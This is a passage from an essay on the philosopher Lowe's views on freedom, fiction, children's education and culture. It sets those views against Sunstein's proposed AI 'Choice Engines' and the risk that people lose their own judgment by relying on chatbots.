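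Lowe also feels strongly about fiction, and thinks people who don't read it miss one of the great things about being human, the capacity to leave daily life behind and imagine other worlds. She grew up without a television until she was about 12, and became obsessed with novels. Reading them sometimes helps her philosophy, because her mind can keep working on a problem while she isn't thinking about it directly, but she is anxious about treating fiction as a means to something else. A chatbot can summarize a novel in seconds for a reader who only wants to know how it ends. Lowe values the reading itself, so novels clearly fit Masley's exception for experiences that are valuable in themselves.

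### Children and culture in the best possible society

In the utopia Lowe described to Yeoh, adults would have a serious obligation to educate children and make them better at reasoning. Children aren't yet fully reasoning creatures and are easy to indoctrinate. They therefore have a right to meet views that their parents don't hold, and to learn established facts, such as that gravity and other countries exist. Lowe doubts that today's schools do this well and wants education run as locally as possible.

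Lowe didn't discuss chatbots in schools, but her view gives her a reason to limit children's use of them that wouldn't apply to adults. Children are still acquiring capacities that adults already have and can choose to neglect.

Culture is more difficult, because adults should be free to choose it but can't choose Mozart if they have never heard of him. Lowe proposes a right to the opportunity to know about works of established significance. She compares life without it to *The Truman Show*, a film in which a man grows up inside a television set without realizing it. She does not yet know which institutions would protect this right. She guesses that people who made more decisions about their own lives would also come to value a greater variety of culture, though she admits this is "probably a bit of a stretch".

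The problem already exists for anyone who relies on recommendations. The Cosmos Institute estimates that recommender systems steer about a fifth of people's waking lives. A music recommender that predicts what a man will like from what he has already played might never offer him Mozart, and he would have no reason to complain.

### Deciding before the technology arrives

Lowe thinks people should settle the ethics of a technology before it exists. She made this argument about artificial wombs, which she expects to bring vast benefits. Once doctors can save a fetus of eight or ten weeks, some of them will, and it will be very hard to argue that they shouldn't. People also tend to justify a practice just because it is already happening.

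It is too late to follow this advice for chatbots, but not for everything that AI might do. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help people choose and that the law might authorize or require. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, a book about steering people towards better choices without removing any options. Choice Engines would make up for missing information and correct biases that lead people to harm their future selves. They would adapt to what each user cares about and leave the final choice to the user. Sunstein also wants legal safeguards, because self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people.

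Suppose a delivery app learned that Lowe regrets eating doughnuts and moved them to the bottom of the menu. She could still scroll down and order one, but she would eat fewer, which is what she wants on reflection. Sunstein could count this as a gain in welfare with no loss of choice. Under Lowe's definition of freedom, it also matters whether she decided against the doughnut or never saw it.

### Can an engine know what is good for someone?

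Sunstein's proposal challenges Lowe's claim that only the person living a life has access to what would make it good. In the Cosmos Institute's account of his paper, Sunstein reads Mill and Hayek as defending free choice on the grounds that the chooser knows best. AI weakens that defence if it has more information than the chooser, for instance about what she will want next year. Lowe concedes in her point about Mozart that people can lack information about what would be good for them.

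Lowe can still distinguish knowing the relevant facts from knowing what to care about. An engine may be able to determine which car is likely to break down, but not whether the buyer should spend the money on a car or on a year of travel.

A Choice Engine has to make value judgments as well as use facts. If it knows that someone eats sensibly all day and has ice cream at 10pm, it has to treat the ice cream either as a lapse or as a pleasure worth keeping. *Brave New Nudge* argues that the engine would then be setting the standard by which it corrects people. Their preferences would gradually adapt to its recommendations until the two matched, and they would feel more rational the whole time. The essay calls this "constitutional drift". Lowe has good reason to share the objection, since the engine would be making a judgment that she thinks only the person can make.

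A partial remedy is to let users set the standard. If Lowe told the app to hide the doughnuts, it would be carrying out her decision, much like the friend who orders for a tired diner. The remedy works less well for someone who asks the app what to want.

The essay's other objection is that choosing makes people better at choosing. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only through use. A woman who accepts the engine's recommendation may get a better car, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs herself. After ten years of accepting recommendations, she can still opt out, but she may have become worse at judging when to do so.

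Lowe holds a similar view about practice and judgment, but research on training raises a problem for both views. If practice mostly improves the task practised, comparing cars makes people better at comparing cars and may not help them choose a career. They would then lose very little by letting AI choose the car. By the same reasoning, arguing with a chatbot about Zeno's paradoxes might not make a person wiser about how to live. Cash and colleagues were discussing basic cognitive abilities, and judgment about one's own life may develop differently. But *Brave New Nudge* needs evidence that it does, which exam scores don't provide.

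### People who stop making the effort

Lowe's condition of active effort addresses several of these worries for people who meet it. Someone who argues with each answer hasn't let the chatbot replace her judgment, and she is unlikely to lose a skill she uses most evenings. The condition only partly addresses Kaufman's worry, because a chatbot is not a colleague. Lowe does say, though, that she likes nothing better than reading philosophy and talking to interesting people about it.

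It doesn't help people who gradually stop. The runner would never have said, at any point, that he was unwilling to do the work. People may also misjudge how they are doing. The Cosmos Institute cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI assistants while believing they were faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still relevant. Fernandes and colleagues (2025) reported that people who knew more about AI were less accurate about their own performance with it. A user who sincerely wants to keep thinking therefore needs some way to check, such as answering a question alone before asking the chatbot.

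The effort is also easier for some people than for others. At one time Lowe took a random work of twentieth-century philosophy off her shelves every day, read it for half an hour, and ended up with about 50,000 words of notes. *Brave New Nudge* predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation will use Choice Engines as tools while others hand over their judgment, and that the division will follow existing inequalities in parenting and education. Lowe's best response is probably her view of what adults owe to children, since people who learn to reason early can rely on the habit later.

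Lowe can say that an adult who stops anyway is neglecting a duty, but she has no obvious remedy. She thinks even the best society would leave people free to choose badly, so she could criticize the runner for neglecting himself and still object if someone took away his app. Companies can make the effort easier without forcing it on anyone. OpenAI has a "study mode" in which, as Boyd notes, ChatGPT asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers, but a student in a hurry can turn it off.
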